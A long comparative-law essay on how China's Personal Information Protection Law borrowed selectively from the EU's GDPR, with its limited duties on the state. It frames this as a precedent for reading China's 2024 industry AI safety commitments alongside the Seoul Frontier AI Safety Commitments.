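# China's Personal Information Protection Law and the GDPR as a Precedent for Reading Chinese AI Safety Commitments

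## The two privacy laws and the two sets of AI commitments

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) is China's general statute on personal data. China's legislature adopted it in August 2021, three years after the European Union began to apply its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and much of its text resembles the GDPR's. The two laws are less alike in how they treat the state. The PIPL puts heavy duties on companies but much lighter ones on the Chinese party-state, the interlocking government and Communist Party that run the country. Scholars call this selective borrowing. *Assessing the Chinese Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and Beyond* (Wang, Chang and Chen, 2025) describes a system that adopts selected parts of foreign models while keeping its own administrative and political logic.

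Something similar seemed to happen in artificial intelligence in 2024. In May, sixteen AI companies, only one of them Chinese, made a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In December, 17 Chinese companies signed their own set, which looked much like the Seoul one. The privacy law has been in force for five years, so it might help in interpreting the newer Chinese commitments, depending on some facts about all four documents.

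### The GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) governs what companies and most public bodies may do with personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. An EU directive sets a goal that each member state writes its own law to reach, while a regulation is itself law throughout the Union. The GDPR's closing article makes it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable" in every member state.

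Article 1 of the GDPR bases the regulation on the fundamental right to the protection of personal data. Fundamental rights have constitutional rank in EU law, so a person can invoke this one against a government as well as a company. Article 1 also has a commercial aim, which accounts of the GDPR tend to skip. Personal data must be able to move freely within the EU, and member states may not block it on privacy grounds.

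Supervisory authorities enforce the GDPR. Every member state must have at least one. Each authority must act with "complete independence", and its members may neither seek nor take instructions from anybody. A government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions of the job. For the most serious breaches, the authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. European states keep some freedom, because the GDPR does not cover the work of police and prosecutors on crime or activities that fall outside EU law.

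### China's three data laws

The PIPL has 74 articles in eight chapters and took effect on 1 November 2021. Article 1 of the National People's Congress's English version, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), lists three purposes: to protect people's "rights and interests" in their personal information, regulate its processing, and promote its reasonable use. The law covers data about people in China, including data that a foreign company handles abroad to sell to them or analyse their behaviour. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual revenue.

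The Chinese legislature's English version of the law can mislead readers who know the GDPR. It uses "personal information processor" for the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The GDPR calls that organisation a "controller" and uses "processor" for a contractor working on a controller's behalf. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, avoids this confusion by using "handler".

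Article 1 also invokes the Chinese Constitution, but Wang and colleagues point out that the Constitution contains no explicit right to privacy, and they regard the rights in the PIPL as more administrative than constitutional. *Data Protection in China*, a commentary from the European cyber policy project EU Cyber Direct, says more bluntly that the idea of a fundamental right does not meaningfully exist in the Chinese legal order and that the PIPL is mostly aimed at private industry.

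China has two other data laws alongside the PIPL. The Cybersecurity Law, adopted in November 2016 and in force since June 2017, covers network security and requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal and "important" data inside China unless they pass a security assessment. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers data of every kind, from factory output to financial transactions, and classifies it by how much its misuse could harm national security or the public interest. Wang and colleagues call the three laws a "troika". A Chinese company that holds customer records must comply with all three, but only the PIPL is mainly about protecting the individual customer.

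All three grew out of a December 2012 decision by the legislature that made consent, necessity and legality the basic conditions for collecting personal data online. That decision had no provisions on liability, and Wang and colleagues consider it largely symbolic. The Cybersecurity Law repeated its principles with nearly as little detail. EU Cyber Direct explains that this is normal in China, where a statute mostly sets principles and gives agencies a mandate to write the working rules. A good part of a Chinese law is therefore found in those rules.

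The set is still changing. China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. This was the first change to the law since its enactment, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). The amendment raised fines, widened the law's reach abroad and added an article supporting AI development. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) presented the article as a framework for both safety and growth.

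### The Chinese bodies involved

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, passed all three data laws. The committee is smaller than the full NPC and meets through the year.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator for personal data. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) explains that it is a single institution with both a state and a party nameplate. It writes rules and imposes fines under its state nameplate. Under its party nameplate, it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and official lists have placed it directly under the Party's Central Committee since 2018. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, a record of the law's passage, lists the commission's general office as one of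 the two principal drafters. Since that office is the CAC under its party name, the CAC helped write the law it enforces.

China's AI commitments come from a different set of institutions. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is a regular government ministry responsible for industrial policy and telecoms, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is its think tank. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a consortium of companies and institutes. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), it works under the ministry's guidance. CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president is the alliance's secretary-general, so the alliance is closely tied to the ministry. This structure is separate from the CAC's, and an industry alliance has no power to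 fine anyone.

### The two sets of AI commitments

The international set is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), or the Seoul Commitments. The two governments announced them on 21 May 2024 on behalf of 16 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The commitments define "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would handle severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The commitments are explicitly voluntary and create no regulator or penalty.

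Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, was the only Chinese developer to sign there. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025 that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That brought the number of signatories to 20. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the same figure.

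The domestic set is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) published in December 2024 with 17 companies as first signatories. Its six commitments cover safety teams, model testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the state-owned carrier China Mobile, and DeepSeek, whose models became famous worldwide a month later. One English translation lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu", so a search by brand name will miss them. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both sets. Moonshot AI, by then a serious competitor in reasoning models, was not among the first signatories of either.

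The Chinese commitments have no legal force. The text describes them as industry self-regulation and invites "the oversight of all stakeholders" but gives stakeholders no means of exercising it. Singer thinks the commitments matter more than this suggests, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely and a ministry backs this one. On 26 July 2025, CAICT and several partners released a successor text in Shanghai, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that work on AI safety, including CAICT. The new version adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and some language on the misuse of AI in high-risk fields.

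The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | NPC Standing Committee issues its decision on online information | EU Cyber Direct |
| November 2016 | China adopts the Cybersecurity Law (in force June 2017) | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2018 | The GDPR begins to apply | European Union |
| October 2020 | First draft of the PIPL appears | Wang and colleagues |
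| June 2021 | China adopts the Data Security Law (in force September 2021) | Wang and colleagues |
| August 2021 | China adopts the PIPL (in force 1 November 2021) | DigiChina |
| May 2024 | 16 organisations agree to the Seoul Commitments | UK and Republic of Korea governments |
| December 2024 | 17 companies sign the Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Singer |
| February 2025 | MiniMax and 01.AI join the Seoul Commitments | MLex |
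| July 2025 | CAICT and partners release the successor framework | CnAISDA |
| January 2026 | The amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect | Library of Congress |

### Form and substance

People who write about the PIPL often describe it as European in form and Chinese in substance. "Substance" can mean several things, and the comparison with AI will be mistaken if it doesn't distinguish between these meanings.

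Form is the text of a law or set of commitments, including its structure, definitions, principles and listed duties. Substance is the purpose the text serves, the institutions it gives power to, and what companies and officials do in practice.

If a woman in Hangzhou asks a shopping app for a copy of the data it holds on her, Article 45 of the PIPL entitles her to it, much as the GDPR would entitle a woman in Hamburg. The two laws match closely here in form, but they differ in purpose, since the German request rests on a fundamental right and the Chinese one on a statute that the legislature could rewrite next year. They also differ in the institutions behind them. If the app refuses, the woman in Hamburg can complain to an authority that is barred from taking orders from the government. The woman in Hangzhou can sue, or she can complain to another department or to the CAC, which is part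 of the Party's own apparatus. Whether either woman ever gets her file is a matter of practice, which can't be determined from the statutes.

"Borrowed form, domestic substance" may mean that the same rule serves a different aim, that a different kind of body administers it, or that people follow it differently. One of these can be true without the others. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion for breaking all three data laws. In its account of the case, DigiChina suspects political motives, and the CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The institution was Chinese and its purpose was perhaps domestic, but the fine had real force. A text that serves domestic ends can still bind the companies under it, sometimes more strictly than its foreign model would.

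Li and Chen (2024), in *From Brussels effect to gravity assists*, expect Chinese privacy law to converge with European law in its principles but diverge from it considerably in practice. Does China's treatment of the GDPR also help predict how far Chinese developers will carry out their AI safety promises? The parallel is imperfect because China's legislature borrowed from the GDPR to write binding law, whereas the AI commitments are promises by companies. The GDPR also came with independent regulators that China could decline to copy, while the Seoul Commitments had no enforcement body.

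## What China took from the GDPR, and how borrowing can be recognised

In comparative law, a legal transplant is the movement of a rule or institution from one legal system to another. Alan Watson, a Scottish historian of Roman law, made the term standard with his 1974 book *Legal Transplants*. In *The Travels and Travails of Chinese Law in Inter-Asia*, Erie and Lin (2025) still consider the legal transplant perhaps the dominant paradigm for how law travels.

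Selective borrowing is narrower, because the legislature deliberately takes only the parts that suit its aims. To show that China did this with the GDPR, we need evidence that particular Chinese rules came from Europe and that the drafters knew about the parts they left out. A finished statute is weak evidence of what its drafters knew, but China also published drafts of the PIPL and official reports on the changes between them.

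### Resemblance without borrowing

Two laws can look alike without one borrowing from the other. Li and Chen start from the work of the political scientist Colin Bennett, who compared Western privacy laws in 1992 and found five possible explanations for their convergence. Emulation, where one state adopts another's law, is borrowing, and a network of experts who swap ideas across borders is a channel for it. The other three are harmonisation through international organisations, common technical problems that push everyone towards the same answer, and coercion by a stronger state. The PIPL contains something like each of these.

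When laws have been harmonised, a provision they share may come from an older law rather than from one another. Article 72 of the PIPL exempts people who handle information for personal or family matters, and the GDPR exempts a "purely personal or household activity". Li and Chen trace this exemption back through the EU's 1995 directive to a Swedish law of 1982, so a Chinese drafter could have taken it from any of several laws that followed the Swedish one.

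Article 13 may be an independent answer to a shared problem. It lets organisations handle data without consent to respond to public health incidents or to protect life, health and property in an emergency. The GDPR has a similar ground for "vital interests", and its recitals mention epidemics. But the drafters' reports, printed with the law in the NPC Standing Committee's official gazette version, *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), give a domestic reason for the clause. Presenting the first draft in October 2020, Liu Junchen, a deputy director of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, attributed it to China's experience with Covid-19, when large-scale data analysis had helped with containment and with reopening the economy. This explanation is believable, though the drafters had probably read the European clause as well.

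Foreign pressure to change a law usually leaves evidence, such as a treaty obligation or a condition for market access. For example, China rewrote much of its trade and intellectual property law to enter the World Trade Organization in 2001. No treaty obliged China to copy the GDPR. The closest the PIPL comes to such evidence is a paragraph of Article 38, added in August 2021 with trade agreements in mind, that allows data to leave China on the terms of treaties China has joined.

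### Whether a rule survives the move

Watson thought that legal rules move easily between societies. Roman law had spread over much of Europe centuries after the society that produced it disappeared, and he concluded that borrowing is the most common source of legal change. In his view, a legislature can take a rule from a very different society without knowing much about how it is used there, and the rule will often work well enough.

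Pierre Legrand replied in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997) that Watson had misunderstood what a rule is. For Legrand, a rule is a form of words together with the meaning a legal community gives them, and this meaning comes from the community's history and habits of thought. Another country can therefore borrow only the words. Its judges supply their own meaning, which makes it a different rule.

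Gunther Teubner disliked the transplant metaphor itself. His *Legal Irritants* (1998) is about good faith, a doctrine that German courts had developed over a century and that a 1993 European directive on consumer contracts brought into British law. Teubner expected British judges to reinterpret the doctrine and British contract law to change in response, with results that nobody in either country had planned, so he called the foreign rule an "irritant". He thought rules that are closely tied to the society around them, for example to the way its economy organises production, cause more upheaval than rules with looser ties, which transfer fairly easily.

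The dispute is partly about what counts as a rule, so evidence can't settle all of it, but one pair of cases is relevant. Li and Chen report that the Guangzhou Internet Court and the EU's Court of Justice both held that a vehicle's identifying number is not, in principle, personal data. The Guangzhou court reasoned that the number alone was unlikely to identify a person and would be hard to combine with other data in practice. The European court used its broader test of whether identification is "reasonably likely". Watson could cite the matching results, and Legrand could cite the different reasoning. However, the Chinese case dates from 2021 and may well rest on an older definition than the PIPL's, so it is weak evidence for either view.

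Erie and Lin also object that talk of transplants obscures the people who bring law from one country to another. They argue that scholars, officials and lawyers do this, and that those on the receiving side choose among several foreign models. Their own cases are countries that have taken law from China, including Cambodia and Vietnam, but the point applies equally when China is the borrower.

### Four tests for borrowing

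Where a rule's words came from is an easier question than what became of their meaning. Four kinds of evidence help to answer it.

Shared wording is the most direct sign of borrowing, provided it is distinctive. Finding "lawful" and "necessary" in two privacy laws means little, because any drafter would use those words. Two drafters are much less likely to arrive separately at an unusual pair of conditions or an exception to an exception.

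Dates can rule out a European text as the model for the Chinese one if the European text appeared later, but they can't show that an earlier text was the model.

An earlier Chinese law with a similar rule weakens the case for borrowing, since legislators tend to copy their own older laws first. But the earlier law may itself have a foreign source. Li and Chen think the rights to correct and delete data and the rule on breach notices in China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law were already modelled on the GDPR, which the EU had adopted that April.

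Drafters' own references to foreign law are the best evidence of borrowing when they concern a particular rule, but general acknowledgements are much weaker evidence. Liu's report says the draft draws fully on useful foreign practice. It mentions the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, the EU, and more than 140 countries and regions with data protection laws, but does not name the GDPR.

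The reports can also be evidence against borrowing. Under Article 69 of the PIPL, a handler is liable for harm unless it can prove that it was not at fault. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, which revised the bill between readings, explained in the NPC Standing Committee's gazette that it had based this wording on the Civil Code. Article 82 of the GDPR is similar, since a controller escapes liability only by proving that it was not responsible, so anyone comparing only the finished texts would probably have concluded that the rule came from Europe.

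### The strongest case: reach beyond China's borders

Article 3 of the PIPL does well on all four tests. In DigiChina's translation, its second paragraph covers organisations abroad when their purpose is to "provide products or services" to people in China, or when they are "analyzing or assessing" those people's activities. Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there.

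The Chinese and European laws use the same two tests, in the same order, to reach foreign companies: selling to people and watching them. This pairing is distinctive because a legislature could use many other tests, such as the nationality of the person harmed or a company's revenue in the country. The EU's own 1995 directive applied to foreign companies that used equipment located in the EU.

The European wording goes back to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). A working paper from the Council of the European Union (2012), where member governments negotiate EU laws, quotes the clause with both conditions already included and records that Belgium asked how anyone would make it effective. The Commission's version covered people "residing in" the Union, whereas the regulation adopted in 2016 covers people "who are in" it,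 whether or not they live there. The Chinese clause also depends on where people are, which is slight evidence that its drafters worked from the finished regulation.

Li and Chen searched earlier Chinese legislation for similar phrases and found none before the draft of October 2020. DigiChina's translation of that draft has both conditions in almost their final form. A year earlier, Zhang and Ge (2019), two scholars at Renmin University, had published their own complete draft law, *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*. Its article on scope has neither condition and covers processing inside China's borders and matters that fall under treaties.

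The drafters' reference to foreign practice is also specific. According to Liu's report, the draft drew on the practice of "relevant countries and regions" to give the law its necessary effect abroad. The same sentence mentions a duty on foreign handlers to set up an office or appoint a representative in China, which is now Article 53 and corresponds to Article 27 of the GDPR. So China adopted two European rules that depend on each other, one extending the law to foreign companies and one giving the regulator somebody local to deal with.

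China may have taken the European formula indirectly. Other countries had copied it by then, including Thailand in its 2019 data protection act, and "relevant countries and regions" could mean any of them. The copying was also partial. Article 3 of the PIPL adds a third situation, "other circumstances provided in laws or administrative regulations", which lets Chinese authorities extend the law's reach later without amending it. For handling inside the country, the PIPL's application depends on where the activity takes place, while the GDPR's depends on whether the organisation has an establishment in the EU.

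Lee's early analysis of the draft, *Personal Data, Global Effects* (2021), singled out the law's reach abroad among its similarities with the GDPR, and that choice has held up well.

### A weak case: the general principles

Articles 5 to 9 of the Chinese law set out general principles, and a quick comparison with the GDPR will show more matches here than almost anywhere else. Handling must be lawful and open, have a clear purpose, and use no more data than that purpose needs. Handlers must maintain the quality of the data and take responsibility for what they do with it. Article 5 of the GDPR covers all of these requirements.

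Much older texts also contain these principles. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines call for limits on data collection, stated purposes, good data quality, openness and accountability. In 1981 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened Convention 108 for signature. It was the first binding treaty on data protection and contains most of the same principles. Li and Chen acknowledge these earlier sources and leave open where the Chinese drafters found the principles.

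In places the PIPL is closer to the OECD guidelines than to the GDPR. The GDPR makes controllers responsible for following its principles and requires them to be able to demonstrate that they do. Article 9 of the PIPL, much like the OECD guidelines, includes only the responsibility. Article 8 requires handlers to ensure the "quality" of information and to avoid harm from inaccurate or incomplete data. "Data quality" is the OECD's own heading, and the OECD guidelines call for complete data, which the GDPR's accuracy principle doesn't. These differences are small and don't prove that the PIPL's wording came from the OECD. The October 2020 version of Article 8 required data to be accurate and up to date, which would fit any of the three international texts.

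The drafting history of Article 5 points to Chinese sources. The October 2020 draft required lawful and proper methods and "sincerity". In August 2021, after complaints about apps that collected too much data, legislators added necessity, which brought the article closer to the conditions in the legislature's 2012 decision on online information. Sincerity, also translated as good faith, is a general doctrine of Chinese civil law, and Li and Chen think its use here restates Article 7 of the Civil Code.

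Similar principles in the two laws are very weak evidence that China borrowed from the GDPR in particular, because China and the EU both drew on ideas that had circulated for forty years.

### The other parallels

Most of the remaining matches fall between these two cases. The ratings below combine the four tests.

| Subject | PIPL | GDPR | Main evidence | Case for borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
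| Reach abroad | Art. 3 | Art. 3(2) | Same pair of conditions; no forerunner; drafters cite foreign practice | Strong |
| General principles | Arts. 5–9 | Art. 5 | Older international and Chinese sources | Weak |
| Definition of personal information | Art. 4 | Art. 4(1) | Broader than earlier Chinese statutes, but the phrase predates the GDPR | Moderate |
| Joint handlers | Art. 20 | Art. 26 | Same elements in the same order | Fairly strong |
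| Withdrawal of consent | Art. 15 | Art. 7(3) | Legislators added two GDPR details between drafts | Fairly strong |
| Access and copies | Art. 45 | Art. 15 | Drafters cite the Civil Code | Weak |
| Erasure | Art. 47 | Art. 17 | A mix of European and Chinese grounds | Moderate |
| Portability | Art. 45 | Art. 20 | Late addition; drafters cite foreign legislation | Strong |
| Impact assessment | Arts. 55–56 | Art. 35 | Similar name and contents | Moderate |
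| Breach notice | Art. 57 | Arts. 33–34 | Duty already in Chinese law; exceptions resemble the GDPR's | Moderate |

China's Cybersecurity Law and Civil Code had defined personal information as information that can identify someone, whereas Article 4 of the PIPL covers all information "related to identified or identifiable natural persons". A list of songs played on an account might not identify anybody, but if the company knows who owns the account, the list relates to that person and the PIPL covers it. *《个人信息保护法（草案）》浅析*, a commentary on the first draft by 段, 蔡 and 胡, three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, includes the definition among the points where the drafters drew on foreign laws, including the GDPR. That may be right, but the OECD guidelines already used the phrase "an identified or identifiable individual" in 1980, so the wording can't establish the GDPR as the source.

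The clause on joint handlers is more distinctive. Article 20 covers organisations that decide together why and how to use data, such as an airline and a hotel chain running a shared loyalty scheme. They must agree on who does what, but customers can exercise their rights against either of them, whatever the agreement says. Article 26 of the GDPR sets out the same rules in the same order. The 1995 directive recognised that organisations could be joint controllers but didn't include these rules.

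The Chinese provision on withdrawing consent moved closer to the European one during drafting. In DigiChina's translation, the October 2020 draft has a single sentence giving people the right to withdraw. The April 2021 revision added that handlers must provide a convenient way to do so, and that withdrawal doesn't undo anything already done with the data. Article 7(3) of the GDPR contains both points, though it requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. The committee credited the changes to comments from legislators, government departments, experts, companies and the public, and mentioned no foreign law. The match in wording still makes a European source likely. Li and Chen also find Chinese counterparts to two other GDPR conditions for valid consent. Article 16 of the Chinese law stops companies from refusing service to people who withhold consent to unnecessary data use, and Article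 31 requires parental consent for children, although the age limits differ.

The rights of access, correction and deletion have a closer source in Chinese law. Liu's report traces them to the Civil Code, which already provided for all three. The right to deletion combines Chinese and GDPR grounds. Article 47 of the PIPL requires deletion when the handler has broken the law or its agreement with the person, which is also the ground in the older Cybersecurity Law. It also requires deletion when the data is no longer needed for its purpose and when the person withdraws consent, which are the first two grounds in Article 17 of the GDPR.

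Portability, the right to have one's data moved to another provider (for instance, from one music service to a competitor), was among the GDPR's main innovations. The PIPL's first draft had no such right, and Zhang and Ge's table of contents doesn't list one either. In August 2021 the committee reported that some legislators, experts, government departments and members of the public wanted to add it by drawing on the legislation of "relevant countries and regions", and it agreed. The drafters therefore acknowledged a foreign source. The Chinese clause is much less detailed than Article 20 of the GDPR, which specifies which data the right covers and requires a machine-readable format. It is one sentence long and applies only where a request meets conditions set by the CAC.

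An impact assessment is a study of a data project's risks that an organisation carries out before starting the project. Liu's report called this a "risk assessment" for "high-risk" activities, and the GDPR also requires an assessment when the risk is high. By August 2021 the name had become "personal information protection impact assessment", close to the GDPR's "data protection impact assessment". Both laws require the study to cover whether the processing is necessary, how it could affect people, and whether the safeguards are good enough. The committee's reports don't explain the change of name.

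Article 57 combines Chinese rules with exceptions that look European. The Cybersecurity Law already had rules on breach notices. Under the newer part of Article 57, a company need not tell the people affected if it has taken steps that effectively prevent harm, but the authorities can order it to tell them anyway. Article 34 of the GDPR has a similar exception followed by a similar power to override it. At the same time, the legislators widened "leaks" to "leaks, tampering and loss", giving consistency with the Civil Code as their reason.

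### The Chinese sources

Several areas of Chinese law had been developing towards the PIPL, beginning with civil law, which moved slowly. Li and Chen describe how, for about two decades until 2009, people could obtain protection for their privacy only by showing damage to their reputation. The Tort Liability Law of 2009 separated privacy from reputation. The Civil Code of 2020 then recognised personal information as a separate interest from the right to privacy, but did not call it a right.

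Criminal law moved faster, with amendments in 2009 and 2015 that made it a crime to sell, supply or obtain personal information illegally in serious cases. Prosecutions were for a time the most common way of enforcing data protection in China. Consumer law contributed a basic system of notice and consent, under considerable American influence, and the 2016 Cybersecurity Law added rights to correction and deletion. The Personal Information Security Specification, a national standard, took effect in May 2018, the month the GDPR began to apply. DigiChina describes its guidelines on consent as granular. The Specification was technically non-binding, but Lee reports that it became the main regulatory reference in China. Chinese practice before the PIPL also had a word for "controller", but the PIPL moved away from European vocabulary by replacing it with "handler".

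Some of this older law is easy to see in the PIPL. Article 10 bans illegal trade in personal information, much as the criminal law does. Article 49 gives close relatives certain rights over a dead person's data, an idea the NPC Standing Committee traced in its reports to a Civil Code rule protecting the names, likenesses and reputations of the dead. The GDPR doesn't apply to the dead. Article 70 lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of large numbers of people. The GDPR has a roughly comparable provision, but the China Consumers Association asked for this one so that the PIPL would match consumer law.

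Even these forerunners may not be purely Chinese. Wayne Wei Wang notes in *Contextualizing Personal Information* that some scholars regard the Chinese concept of privacy as itself a transplant. He finds an older native idea, *yinsi*, which covered shameful or sexual secrets. A 1956 decision of the legislature used it as a ground for closing trials to the public, and the modern word for privacy entered a statute only in 1982. The search for domestic forerunners needs a cutoff, and a sensible one for judging the GDPR's influence is the set of Chinese rules in force when the EU adopted it.

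### From the scholars' drafts to the statute

European ideas reached the legislature largely through law professors. According to Li and Chen, Chinese legal scholars, mostly in civil law, write complete draft statutes, both commissioned and unsolicited, that can considerably influence the official text.

A State Council office commissioned the first draft of a personal information protection law in 2005 from a team under Zhou Hanhua. Its principles, individual rights and legal grounds for using data followed the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, but it had separate rules for the public and private sectors. A 2017 draft led by Wu Xiaoling, a delegate to the National People's Congress, showed clear signs of the GDPR's influence. It expanded individual rights and recognised informational self-determination, a person's right to decide what happens to their own data.

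Zhang Xinbao, one of the two Renmin scholars, led the 2019 draft. Zhang and Ge drew on a wider range of sources. In their foreword, they credit principles "commonly held" internationally, and they took their rules on marketing calls from abroad, naming Singapore as one source. They kept the older Chinese definition of personal information, based on whether the data can identify someone. They also included an article on sending data to countries with an equivalent level of protection, which resembles the EU's system of approving foreign countries as "adequate". The PIPL has no such article. The Chinese legal community clearly knew of the EU system, so the omission looks more like a choice than an oversight.

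The scholars' drafts account for the general structure of the PIPL better than for its most European clauses. The 2019 draft lacks the test for when the law applies abroad, the broad definition of personal information and the right to portability. These entered the text, or at least became public, during the official drafting.

The official work took a long time to start. The National People's Congress put a personal information law in the second tier of its legislative plan for 2008 to 2013, and moved it to the first tier in the plan that began in 2018. That year the Legislative Affairs Commission and the CAC's party-side office began drafting. They commissioned experts to collect Chinese and foreign legislation and write a research report, which would have given the drafters ready access to the European text.

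China's drafters had other models to choose from. Li and Chen note that Chinese experts had cited American law as a competitor to the European approach, and an article in IPS Journal says China leaned towards the lighter American system early on before turning to the GDPR. In the same article, Han Xinhua, a law professor at the Communication University of China, calls the finished law "inspired very much by GDPR" and mentions its definitions, storage limits and impact assessments. Han is a well-placed observer but not one of the drafters, so these comments support the general picture but don't establish where any single article of the law came from.

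Legislators both added and removed European-sounding material. Article 1 of the October 2020 draft listed the "lawful, orderly, and free flow of personal information" among its aims, echoing the free movement of data in Article 1 of the GDPR. The law they passed ten months later doesn't mention free flow.

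## What China changed: state control over personal data

The PIPL's missing reference to free flow is a small departure from the GDPR. The larger departures add up to state-centric data control, in which the state decides how data may be used and moved while few rules bind the state itself. The EU doesn't fit this definition because, although it also restricts where companies may send personal data, its governments face courts and regulators that they don't control. A state that left companies alone but read everybody's files wouldn't fit it either.

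### The rules for state organs

The PIPL applies to the Chinese state. DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), an analysis of the law's first draft, lists the "state organs" it covers: legislatures, courts, prosecutors' offices, supervision commissions, military commissions and government departments at every level. The PIPL is broader here than the GDPR, which leaves criminal law enforcement to a separate directive. The list doesn't include Communist Party organs. People can take complaints about the Party to its own discipline inspection authorities.

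State organs have their own section of the law, Articles 33 to 37, which overrides the general rules where the two conflict. In the legislature's English version, reproduced in China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021), Article 34 lets a state organ handle personal information to perform its statutory duties, as long as it keeps to the powers and procedures in "laws and administrative regulations" and does no more than those duties require. It doesn't need consent, because Article 13 makes statutory duties a separate legal ground. Article 35 requires it to notify the people concerned unless a law or regulation calls for confidentiality or waives notice, or unless notice would hinder its work. Article 36 requires it to store the data in China and carry out a security assessment before sending any abroad. Article 37 extends these rules to other bodies that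 administer public affairs under legal authority.

The exemption from notice also limits people's access to their own data. Article 45 gives people the right to see and copy their data, except when Articles 18 and 35 excuse the handler from giving notice. Suppose a city's housing bureau is matching tenants' records against tax files and thinks that telling the tenants would hinder the project. The tenants then lose both the notice and the right to see their files. The law doesn't name anyone outside the bureau to judge whether notice would in fact hinder the project.

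Critics see a licence for surveillance here. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad, was sceptical even before China passed the law. In a passage that Li and Chen quote, she describes China as deploying data "as a tool for social control" and warns that European rules on paper may not be meaningfully applied there. *Adaptive Sovereignty* (Su and Zhang, 2025), a study of Chinese legislation on cross-border data, cites other scholars who question how strong privacy protection can be when state bodies keep broad surveillance powers. The law's text partly supports the critics, because an agency's statutory duties can be very wide, especially under China's national security laws.

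Li and Chen find the Chinese law's articles on state organs "not much different" on paper from the GDPR's treatment of public tasks. Article 6 of the GDPR lets an authority process data without consent when it needs to do so for a task in the public interest or to exercise official authority. Article 23 allows member states to restrict the rights to notice and access for reasons of national security, public security or taxation. A housing bureau in Germany could therefore match tenants' records without asking them, and a German law could excuse it from telling them.

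Their comparison works well for the powers but less well for the conditions attached to them. In the EU, the law behind a public task must be proportionate to a legitimate aim. A restriction under Article 23 needs a legislative measure, must respect the essence of fundamental rights, and must be "necessary and proportionate" in a democratic society. The measure must also specify, where relevant, the purposes, the kinds of data, the storage periods and the safeguards against abuse. It need not be an act of parliament, so the gap between the EU and China is smaller than it might seem. But the Chinese housing bureau can skip the notice without any such measure, and necessity is the only one of these conditions that clearly applies to it.

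The difference grows when an agency breaks the law. Under Article 68 of the PIPL, a higher organ or the data regulators order the agency to correct itself and discipline the officials responsible. The law provides fines for companies but not for state organs. The absence of fines alone proves little, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether its regulators may fine public bodies. Whether anyone outside the government can intervene matters more. DigiChina reported that Chinese courts can't hear administrative lawsuits about foreign policy or national defence, are reluctant to judge national security matters, and seldom rule against agencies in other cases. It doubted that individuals had any formal remedy against bodies such as legislatures and courts, and called the draft's application to all state organs "largely aspirational".

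DigiChina did see the draft as adding legal checks on the ordinary work of government, and noted that China had prosecuted government staff, including police officers, for leaking or selling private information. One of those checks, in Article 36 of the draft, barred state organs from publishing personal information or giving it to others, including other state organs, without consent or legal authorisation. The legislature dropped this clause from the final law's section on state organs. The law's general articles on sharing and disclosure require consent, but Article 13 appears to waive this where an organ is performing its statutory duties. The deleted clause would have had some practical effect, because official policy encourages Chinese agencies to pool their data for efficiency.

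### How missing detail creates discretion

Li and Chen say the PIPL's drafters "reverse-detail" the GDPR, turning provisions that the EU had made specific back into general ones. This is one of the ways the PIPL leaves the state room to act.

Both laws let an organisation keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR allows longer storage only for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics, and it requires safeguards in each case. Article 19 of the PIPL applies the limit "except as otherwise provided by laws and administrative regulations". The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, so it can create a new exception without returning to the legislature.

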